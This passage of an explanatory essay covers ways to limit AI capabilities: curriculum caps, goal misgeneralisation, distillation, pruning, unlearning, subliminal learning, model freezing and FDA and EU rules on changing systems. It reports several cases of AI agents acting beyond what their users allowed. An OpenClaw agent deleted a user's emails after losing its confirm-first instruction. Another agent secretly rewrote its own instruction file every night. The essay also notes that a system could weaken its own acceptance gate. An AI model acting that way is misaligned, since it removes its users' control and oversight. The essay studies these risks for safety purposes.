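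This result would be very useful to the firm if its assumptions held. The theorems cover supervised learning, in which the data come with correct answers, and they assume that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A self-generated curriculum breaks that assumption by design, because the next task depends on how the agent did on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues accept that such data would need different mathematical tools. They also point out that the gate needs protection, since a system that can edit its own acceptance rule may gain by weakening it.

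The capacity gate also barely constrains a network of fixed size. A model with seven billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ different functions, so the VC dimension of its possible yes-or-no rules is at most 112 billion. Practising on new exercises changes the weights but not this limit, so Zhao and colleagues' model could write and solve exercises forever without getting any closer to the cap. A cap this high also gives no useful guarantee for a realistic amount of data.

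Finally, the guarantee covers generalisation, not safety. True error means error on whatever task the developer has chosen, so a system that became steadily better at finding security flaws could pass both gates every time.

### Which caps limit the finished system

How much of a cap still holds after training depends mostly on what the model knew at the start. The table compares an agent that starts from random weights, like POET's walker, with a general language model that a developer trains further.

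| Cap on | Agent trained from scratch | Pretrained language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator's parameters | Limits breadth if the inputs and actions are narrow too | Limits only the new practice |
| Checker's domain | Limits which skills earn reward | Same, but other skills may improve as well |
| Difficulty | Limits level loosely | Limits level loosely |
| Computation | Limits level for a given method | Limits only what is added |
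| Information | Strictly limits knowledge | Comes too late for what the model already knows |
| Capacity | Strictly limits both breadth and level if very small | Far too high to exclude particular skills |

Of the six caps, only those on information and capacity firmly limit an agent's ability, and only if the agent is trained from scratch. The others mainly limit its training. For a pretrained model, all six mainly limit training, at least at the model sizes developers find useful. Developers can still use the caps to avoid strengthening certain abilities.

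A robot with a small network, trained on no text and only a few kinds of household object, would probably have bounded capabilities. It would probably also be worse at understanding what its owner wants than a rival's robot built on a general model, so the firm has the most commercial reason to avoid the cap that is most likely to work.

### How a tight cap can leave the agent with the wrong goal

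A cap that excludes unusual situations can make the product's aims harder to get right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so an agent that has learned to go to the corner behaves just like one that has learned to go to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first agent navigates just as skilfully but still goes to the corner, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

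Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training for the highest average reward may well stop before correcting such a small loss. But in the mazes where the agent goes wrong, its regret can be close to 1. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep building those mazes until the agent learns to follow the cheese.

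Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for each method. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training mazes separate the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of mazes from the same space. For the second result, they assume the agent can observe the whole maze.

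They then trained agents in three small grid worlds, varying the share of telling mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With random sampling, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, while in the third 1% was enough to prevent this. Methods that favoured high-regret mazes usually needed far fewer telling ones. The strongest method was a version of ACCEL, which edits existing mazes, that was given each maze's true best score. It kept agents on the intended goal in all three worlds at every share above zero.

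Developers rarely know the true best score outside such simple worlds. When ACCEL had to estimate it, it did worse than random sampling in the world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in that world's most informative mazes, so ACCEL underestimated the best scores possible in them and neglected those mazes. The proof also depends on the reward being correct in rare situations, which a designer is likely to have overlooked.

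The results matter for caps because the guarantee covers only what the generator can build. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a telling one, and the agents misgeneralised when there were no telling mazes to start from. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could make this change, ACCEL was able to prevent misgeneralisation even with no telling mazes in the original training mixture. No generator could have done so under a cap that fixed the cheese in the corner.

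The dishwasher firm could easily make such a mistake. If it restricts its simulator to kitchens where everything on the worktop is dirty crockery, a robot that loads dirty dishes and a robot that loads whatever is on the worktop will earn the same reward. The two behave differently when a customer leaves a phone beside the plates. A generator that could put phones, keys and other objects on the worktop would probably have exposed the problem, provided that the reward penalised washing them.

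The firm therefore does better to limit the jobs and leave the circumstances open. The generator can vary the kitchen and its contents widely while the robot's only job is to load the dishwasher. This makes the robot more capable, since it must learn to recognise and work around many more things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning from Ngo and others that more robust skills could make matters worse if the goal is still wrong. Limiting the jobs also assumes that a robot can learn to load dishwashers well by practising only that job. If it needs practice at other jobs too, the firm will have to allow them in training and try to remove the extra abilities afterwards.

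## Extracting a narrow service from a broadly trained model

Training a model broadly and then narrowing it takes a lot of extra work, which makes sense only if narrow training would not have been enough. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI* for which narrow training was clearly not enough.

Each network received a string of 0s and 1s. Four of the digits acted as switches, and each switch stood for a fixed group of four positions among the other 64. With one switch on, the network had to output whether that switch's group contained an odd or an even number of 1s. With all four on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. The network had to learn which positions belonged to which switch.

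The combined question is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance. The remaining digit can change whether the total is odd or even. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that can already answer the four small questions only has to combine the answers. For example, if three groups are odd and one is even, the total is odd.

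Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five questions, and 27 learned the combined question within two billion examples. None of another 40 networks trained only on the combined question did. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to read widely. But POET's walker benefited from broader training in a somewhat similar way, since it learned to stand upright only after it encountered stumps. A developer may therefore want an open-ended curriculum even for a product with one job.

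### Three ways to make the smaller product

Suppose a firm wants to sell a service that designs electronic circuits. A customer asks for a circuit that converts 12 volts to 5 and delivers two amps, and the service returns a list of parts and connections. The firm has a general model that trained for months on problems it generated in physics, mathematics and programming. The model designs circuits very well, but it also writes software and has learned a good deal of chemistry, and the firm wants to sell only the circuit design.

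Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher. The firm shows both models the same unfinished design and compares the probabilities they give to each possible next part. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the gap, and repeats this over many designs. The usual measure of the gap is

$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to part $v$. If the teacher gives 70% to a capacitor, 20% to a resistor and 10% to a coil, while an untrained student gives a third to each, the gap is about 0.30. It falls to zero when they agree. The firm could also train the student on the teacher's finished designs alone, but the student would then never learn that a resistor had been the second choice.

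Pruning starts from the general model and deletes pieces of it. For each neuron $g$, Michaud and colleagues calculate

$$s_g=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta)-L(\theta_{-g})\right]\right|,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the model's error on an example of the wanted task and $L(\theta_{-g})$ is its error with that neuron switched off. They delete the neurons with the lowest scores first, then train the remaining network on the wanted task to repair the damage.

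Unlearning keeps the whole network but changes its weights so that it does badly on examples of an unwanted ability. The simplest version minimises $L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$, which lowers the error on wanted examples and raises it on unwanted ones. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model towards equal probabilities for every possible answer on unwanted material. A third, RMU, scrambles the network's internal activations on that material.

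Distillation and pruning need a sample of what the firm wants to keep, whereas unlearning needs a sample of what it wants to remove. For a circuit-design service, the sample to remove would include nearly everything people know. Unlearning is therefore better suited to removing a few known hazards than to making a product narrow.

### Why pruning does not cleanly separate skills

If each skill had its own neurons, the firm could delete the neurons for the skills the service doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two families of the odd-or-even questions. They pruned each network as much as they could while preserving its ability to answer the combined question from one family, then gave it 1,000 steps of repair training on that question alone. Many of the networks could still partly answer the combined question from the other family. How entangled the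 two families were depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training, so a developer could not predict it from the design.

They had more success when they trained the networks first with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

The inner sum covers all the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, they could prune more heavily, and the unwanted question did not come back at any level of pruning.

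Pruning also reached 97% accuracy at recognising handwritten even digits with smaller networks and fewer examples than distillation needed. Michaud and colleagues then made small language models for predicting Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, took much less new data than distilling a new network from a larger Llama model. This comparison favours pruning, though, because Llama-3.2-1B had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, while the new network started untrained.

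Two details make the result less useful for safety. After some repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones with the lowest scores, so the method had apparently not found a set of "Python neurons". Michaud and colleagues also did not test what else the digit and language models could do, so the small models they made, though good at one thing, were not necessarily narrow.

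Extracting a narrow service from a general model depends on how the model's abilities are organized. If the model is a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to extract the ones a service needs. A narrow system of equal strength may be very hard to build if the general model's ability comes from one unified method of reasoning instead. Ngo's point that people use the same faculties for most tasks suggests a unified method, but nobody has settled the question.

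### Retraining as a test of removal

A model that fails at an unwanted task may have lost the ability or may only have stopped showing it. Researchers tell the two apart by retraining the model on that task and measuring how fast the skill returns.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this test to show how little a model's answers reveal about the abilities it retains. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model, and a third model that started with random weights, to imitate the English-only model until all three gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they retrained the models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the originally bilingual model recovered quickly, while the other two learned slowly, at about the same rate.

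A developer would not normally have the English-only model, so Lee and colleagues next applied unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher, distilling it into a network with random weights. This student was much harder to retrain than its teacher, and in some cases it came close to a model that had never seen the removed material. The same approach worked when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

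Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. A larger $\alpha$ makes the removed skill harder to restore but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

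The method worked less well on a realistic case. Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. The knowledge became harder to restore, but scores on a general-knowledge test fell by about 4.9% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

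Research from 2026 mostly confirms that unlearning without this extra step is shallow. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on a small number of relevant examples fully restored the removed knowledge, while irrelevant examples did not. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some other models in that study seemed to resist retraining only because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its best model, produced with a different rule for updating the weights, stayed close to one that had never seen the removed data, even after retraining on a tenth of that data. However, the test measured how easily the model could reproduce particular answers, which is narrower than measuring a skill.

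### Planning the removal before training

A developer can also decide before training which part of a network should hold an unwanted skill. Training changes the network's weights, and *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to block some of those changes depending on the data. For example, training on text about viruses might change only one small region, which the developer later deletes.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, refined this method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer's weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the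 whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They then retrained the model on a mixture of text that was half biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained normally on everything. They did the same with a model that had gone through RMU and with two that had never seen certain articles. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

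| How they kept biology out | Retraining steps to restore it | Biology text used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU, after normal training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, later deleted | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Its main advantage over leaving articles out is that it still works when labels are missing. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Once a region had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that region too.

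*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four small removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 possible products. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, removing a module gave results similar to leaving its data out of training. By contrast, retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed unlearning done with MaxEnt.

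Removal was only partial, however. When half the training data had no labels, the model without a given module still predicted text from that field about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Leaving out the labelled data instead produced a model that did about as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. Some of the remaining ability is general skill with language, which no module contains. Roland and colleagues accept that wanted and unwanted abilities may be impossible to separate if they overlap enough.

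Adding removable parts after a model has been trained is also hard. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move a trained model's hazardous biology knowledge into parts that a developer can delete. After deletion, the rest of the network still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a biology test, until a further clean-up removed that remainder.

These methods would need some adaptation for an open-ended curriculum. Somebody has to decide which skills to isolate and label at least some of the data, but a self-generated curriculum produces exercises that nobody foresaw. The generator could perhaps label its own exercises by subject, but a subject label would not have revealed that practice on programs made Zhao and colleagues' models better at mathematics. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the further training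 that language models normally receive after learning from text.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student trained only on circuits may still pick up unrelated traits from its teacher, so distillation may not be the safest method for the circuit firm, even though it appears to be. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait that its training data never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a student on the numbers, which never mentioned the trait. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered enthusiastically that it was cats.

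The effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why that should matter. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved a small distance $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

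$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A single training step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever the examples reveal any difference between them. The examples can be about numbers or circuits. The calculation does not cover further steps or guarantee that any particular trait carries over, and the result no longer follows if the student starts from a different point than the teacher did.

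Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can still happen in that case. They gave small language models a preference for some animal, trained students on numbers those models had written, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the preference among those |
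| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Different starting weights greatly weakened the effect here, but they helped much less when the student imitated the teacher's probabilities. In that setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own starting model did. This is worrying for the circuit firm because Lee and colleagues also trained their students on probabilities.

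The effect arises partly because a teacher biased toward bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, even if the word never appears in its output. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, the effect shrank sharply, though it didn't always disappear. A student that can output only parts and connections would not have those words to learn from.

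Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training that adjusts only a few added weights, whereas Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained all the weights. They worked mostly with small models and harmless preferences. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) also passed to the student this way.

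These results differ from those of Lee and colleagues, whose students did not pick up unwanted abilities, but the teachers were also different. Lee and colleagues had first suppressed the unwanted ability, so the teacher's outputs contained little of it to copy, while Cloud's teacher had an active preference that affected its choice of numbers. A language also takes far more information to specify than a preference for cats, which might even be small enough to avoid Drexler's penalty on length.

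Pruning takes little compute, but this makes it less attractive because a pruned model keeps its teacher's weights. Distillation can have the same problem. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), developers often start the student from weights derived from the teacher because the student then learns better.

### What the circuit firm would have to show

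Systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and great skill, so a developer can reduce the risk by limiting any of the three. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well but can do little else and does not act on its own. A robotic lawn mower acts on its own but is neither general nor highly skilled. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and skill, but it would pose little risk of loss of control because it could only drive.

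The circuit firm sells skill, so it has to limit autonomy and generality instead. Autonomy is easier to limit, because the service can return a design without ordering parts, running software or contacting anyone. Methods for limiting generality are not always reliable, as the retraining tests show, and the resulting products are not always competitive.

The firm's best plan is probably to apply unlearning to the general model for the most dangerous subjects, then distil its circuit designs into a small network with random starting weights. Before calling the result narrow, it would have to show several things:

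- **The student can do the job.** It should come close to the general model on circuits that neither has seen. If it does not, customers will prefer the general model, and the firm will have made a safe product that nobody uses.
- **Its weights have no hidden history.** The firm should document where the starting weights came from and every set of data that changed them.
- **It lacks the teacher's other abilities.** The firm needs to test the abilities the teacher had, with a battery of tests that goes well beyond electronics.
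- **The missing abilities are slow to return.** The firm can divide the data needed to restore an ability by the data needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. With strict filtering as the comparison, Shilov and colleagues' figures give 13/92, or 0.14, for RMU and 1 for the deleted region. The circuit designer should score close to 1.
- **It has not picked up the teacher's habits.** The firm could train a control student on designs from another source and compare the two. A habit might be as dull as always choosing one manufacturer's parts. This check finds only the traits that somebody thinks to look for.
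- **Users cannot easily supply what is missing.** Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without some piece of knowledge could still use it if a user put it in the prompt. A form with boxes for voltage, current and price leaves much less room for this than a chat window.

The form would also let the firm use a much smaller student and test it far more thoroughly, because a student that reads only numbers doesn't have to understand English or as much about the world in which people use circuits. But it couldn't help a customer who doesn't yet know what voltage to ask for. Even the strictest version would limit only the student's range of skills, not how people use them, since the same skill can design a charger or the trigger for a bomb.

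## Freezing the model before deployment

The circuit firm's checks all apply to one particular set of weights, so the results help customers only if they get those weights. The firm can ensure this by freezing the model, which means ending all weight updates, testing the final checkpoint and selling exact copies of it. This relies on Drexler's point that a system can keep its competence after it stops learning. But a freeze holds constant only the part of a product's behaviour that comes from its weights, and in current systems much of it has other sources.

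### Why evidence builds up for a fixed model

Suppose the firm has its model design 3,000 circuits and none of them overheats. If the true rate of overheating designs were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be

$$(1-p)^{3000},$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ is above about 0.1%. The firm can be fairly confident that fewer than one design in 1,000 overheats. If customers then order another 27,000 designs and none of those overheats either, the limit falls to about one in 10,000. Both figures assume that future requests resemble the past ones.

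A model that updates itself every night never builds up a record like this. If it produces 100 designs a day, a day without failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%, and the next day's designs come from a different model. The firm would need evidence that one night's training changes very little, since training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to change how it answered questions unrelated to code.

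Faults are also easier to investigate in a frozen model, because an engineer can run the same weights on the same request. Sheth and colleagues point out that faults are hard to investigate in a system that keeps evolving, because the investigator has to recreate the system's internal state at the time of the fault and the feedback that led to that state.

### Safety judged at one time

Sheth and colleagues express the underlying problem in a formula. Let $A_{t'}$ be what an open-ended system produces at time $t'$, let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm it does, and let $M_t$ stand for everything an observer has learned by time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk is

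$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\right],$$

and the output counts as acceptably safe if this is no higher than some threshold $\varepsilon$. A safety certificate fails to carry over when

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\varepsilon.$$

In words, the observer judges one output safe, but a later output is over the threshold.

Suppose the outputs are the circuit firm's successive checkpoints, harm is the number of dangerous designs per 1,000, and the threshold is 1. On day 10, an inspector estimates the risk at 0.4 for the checkpoint due on day 11 and at 3 for the one due on day 40. If training continues and customers always get the latest version, by day 40 they will be using a checkpoint that the day-11 approval doesn't cover. If the firm freezes the model on day 11, customers will still be using the day-11 checkpoint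 on day 40. The two risks in the formula are then the same number, so one can't be below the threshold while the other is above it, and this kind of failure can't happen.

The inspector could still be wrong about the day-11 checkpoint. Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knows at time $t$, so strictly the formula describes an inspector who can already foresee that the later version will be worse. A more worrying case is an inspector who estimates 0.4 on day 10 and learns on day 40 that the true figure for the same checkpoint was 3. A freeze does not prevent that mistake, but it gives people time to discover it before the product changes again.

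As with open-endedness, the result depends on what counts as an output. If each circuit is an output, a frozen model keeps producing new ones because customers keep making new requests. A model that passed every test on circuits below 50 volts may design something dangerous when a customer asks for 400 volts. To rule this out, the firm has to limit the requests as well as freeze the weights. It could do so through its form, which has boxes for voltage and current.

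### Learning without changing the weights

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team built AdA specifically to adapt during a task with its weights fixed, and it could do so (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023).

In AdA's world, hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The agent may know only that some rule exists, so it has to experiment. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world returns to its starting state. The agent's memory carries over between trials and is cleared only when the agent starts a different task.

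During training, the agent had one to six trials at each task. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured agents that used the early trials to discover the rules and the later ones to exploit them.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that it had not met in training. On more than 80% of them, its score on the last trial was higher when it had more trials. It continued to improve with up to 13 trials, more than twice the largest number it had in training. Thirteen of the longest trials take less than nine minutes in total. In one handmade task, the agent had to find out which objects to combine and which combinations led to a dead end. After eight trials, or a few minutes of practice, the frozen agent did nearly as well on this task as a version that the team had trained further on the handmade tasks.

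Human players also tried the 30 handmade tasks and improved at a similar rate to AdA. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the players complained of lag. AdA could not solve one task that people could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This kind of tool use very rarely came up in AdA's training world.

The curriculum contributed much to this ability. Agents did much better when they trained on tasks at the edge of what they could do than when they trained on random ones. Prioritized Level Replay, which estimates regret, had its largest advantage over a simpler filter when the agents had many trials. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than a pool of 200 million. Each comparison used a single training run, because the team had seen little variation between runs, but the results suggest that the features that make a curriculum open-ended also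 produce an agent that changes more after the freeze.

A developer who wants less of this may be able to leave out the practice in learning across trials without losing much performance on jobs where only the first attempt counts. An agent trained only on single trials matched AdA on first attempts, though this may not hold for other products.

Language models now do much the same thing. An engineer can paste a page of unfamiliar notation into a conversation, and the model will often use it correctly from then on. A freeze caps how far the product can move from the version the firm tested if the firm also clears the conversation between jobs and if its tests gave the model as many attempts and as much material as a real job would.

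### Memory, instructions and tools

Many agents keep notes from one job to the next, and some can edit their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe two cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's accounts and files. Neither case required changing the model's weights.

In one case, a user told an agent to ask for confirmation before it acted on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program compressed earlier material to make room, and the instruction to ask first was lost. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues take this case from a report by Julia Flynn in *The San Francisco Standard*.

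The other case concerns SOUL.md, a text file that tells an OpenClaw agent how to behave. An agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to this file, and the user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. The evidence here is weaker because it comes from an online guide to setting permissions for such agents, but nothing about the case is technically surprising. Sheth and colleagues note that users can now install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let an agent change its settings, instructions and memory without asking.

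The inbox case mainly shows that it matters where a limit is placed. The instruction to ask first was just text in the model's memory, so it could be lost like any other text there. If the mail program had required the user to click a button before it deleted anything, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without doing any damage. In the SOUL.md case, an equally simple remedy is to make the file read-only for the agent.

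A firm that wants its product to stay as it was when tested therefore has several things to hold fixed.

| Part of the product | How it can change behaviour | How to hold it fixed | What the customer loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Further training | End all updates | Improvements until the next release |
| Working memory | Learning during a job | Clear it after each job | Anything the system worked out last time |
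| Stored notes | Lessons and preferences build up | Keep none, or let only people edit them | Having to state preferences again |
| Instructions | The agent rewrites its own guidance | Make the file read-only | Automatic adjustment to new needs |
| Tools and add-ons | New abilities arrive from outside | Approve a fixed list of versions | New functions as they appear |

The last row can be the hardest to enforce when a product is popular. According to Sheth and colleagues, OpenClaw had more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, and its public registry offered over 5,400 add-ons. No developer could have tested the model with every combination of them. A web browser can lead to new behaviour even if the tool itself is fixed, because the pages it loads keep changing.

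The losses in the table are mostly tolerable for a dishwasher robot, and the firm could let it store only a map of the kitchen. They are harder to accept for an assistant that handles someone's correspondence for months, since much of its value comes from what it remembers.

### A system that rewrites its own program

In the OpenClaw cases, the changes were a side effect. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to build a system that changes itself as much as possible while the underlying language model stays frozen. A hyperagent is a Python program with two parts. The task agent does a job, such as deciding whether a conference should accept a research paper. The meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code, so the system can change how it improves itself.

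The system starts with one simple hyperagent and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have produced few working offspring.
2. The parent writes a modified version of itself.
3. The system scores the new version on a set of tasks.
4. It adds the new version to the archive, where it can become a parent in turn.

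After 100 rounds, the researchers took the best version from each run and tested it on tasks the system had not used. The table gives the median of five runs.

| Job | First version | Best version after the run | Comparison designed by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting whether a paper was accepted | 0% | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

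The first row exaggerates the improvement. The first version scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning that format. The later versions still did better than a reviewing program that other researchers had written, without changing any weights.

The hyperagents had also become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues moved them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and let them produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The best of these agents reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% for those produced by the original meta agent. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 62 points, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 10. Among other things, the meta agents had written themselves a system for tracking scores and a persistent memory of what had worked.

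According to an entry in that memory, version 64 predicted 61% of the decisions on papers correctly and would have accepted about half of the papers. Version 66, after an overcorrection, predicted 52% correctly and would have accepted 94%. A firm that tested version 64 but shipped version 66 would have sold a very different reviewer from the one it tested, even though both versions used the same language model.

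In a system like this, the model is frozen from the beginning, so the advice to "freeze the model" is almost meaningless. The firm would have to freeze the whole program, including its notes and tools. That is technically easy, since the archive holds a copy of every version, but nothing in the design marks any version as finished. The run ends after the number of rounds the researchers allowed. They then choose a version by its score, and the latest version may not be the best.

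The experiment is less open-ended than its design might suggest, because the tasks were fixed and, in the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system scored versions or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. However, one of the next steps they name is a curriculum that generates new tasks, which would remove one of the few fixed parts of the system.

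### Releases that learn in steps

Firms rarely freeze a product forever. They train a new version, test it, freeze it and release it, then start again. Customers have a stable product if this happens once a year, but if it happens every night with automatic tests, the product is effectively learning continually. The tests then need to catch changes that are too small to notice in any single release.

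Medical regulators have already had to work out rules for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This suits a scalpel better than a program that could improve with every new batch of scans. A law of December 2022 therefore allows the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, as part of a "predetermined change control plan". The agency's guidance on AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks for a plan with three parts:

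- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance covers changes that people make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". For automatic changes, it suggests that manufacturers limit how far updates can go. A plan should contain only a limited number of changes, each of which must be specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a program on more images of the same type, or to support a new make of scanner. A manufacturer that cannot resolve a new version's test failure must record it and leave the change out.

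The FDA also recommends comparing every new version with both the previous version and the original. To see why, suppose a hypothetical manufacturer makes a program that looks for skin cancer, and accepts an update if the share of cancers it finds is at most one percentage point lower than that of the version it is compared with.

| Version | Cancers found | Change from previous version | Change from original |
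| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 94.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Update 2 | 93.4% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Update 3 | 92.6% | −0.8 | −2.4 |

Every update passes if the manufacturer compares it only with the previous version, but comparison with the original stops the decline at the second update. A developer of any frequently updated service could adopt this rule and apply it to unwanted abilities as well as wanted ones. Otherwise, an ability that grows slightly with each release would go unnoticed.

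The FDA's firmest limit is that changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same condition in its summary of the current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025. The guidance itself is only advice, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product.

This limits only how the device is used, and the model inside may be able to do other things. That hardly matters for a small network that reads images, but it would matter for a device built on a general language model.

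It is unclear how many manufacturers have adopted continuous learning. Reporting on the December 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. The FDA said then that automatic updates add complexity and encouraged manufacturers to discuss them before applying.

#### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider has to assess such a system before selling it, and a new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented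 do not count as substantial modifications.

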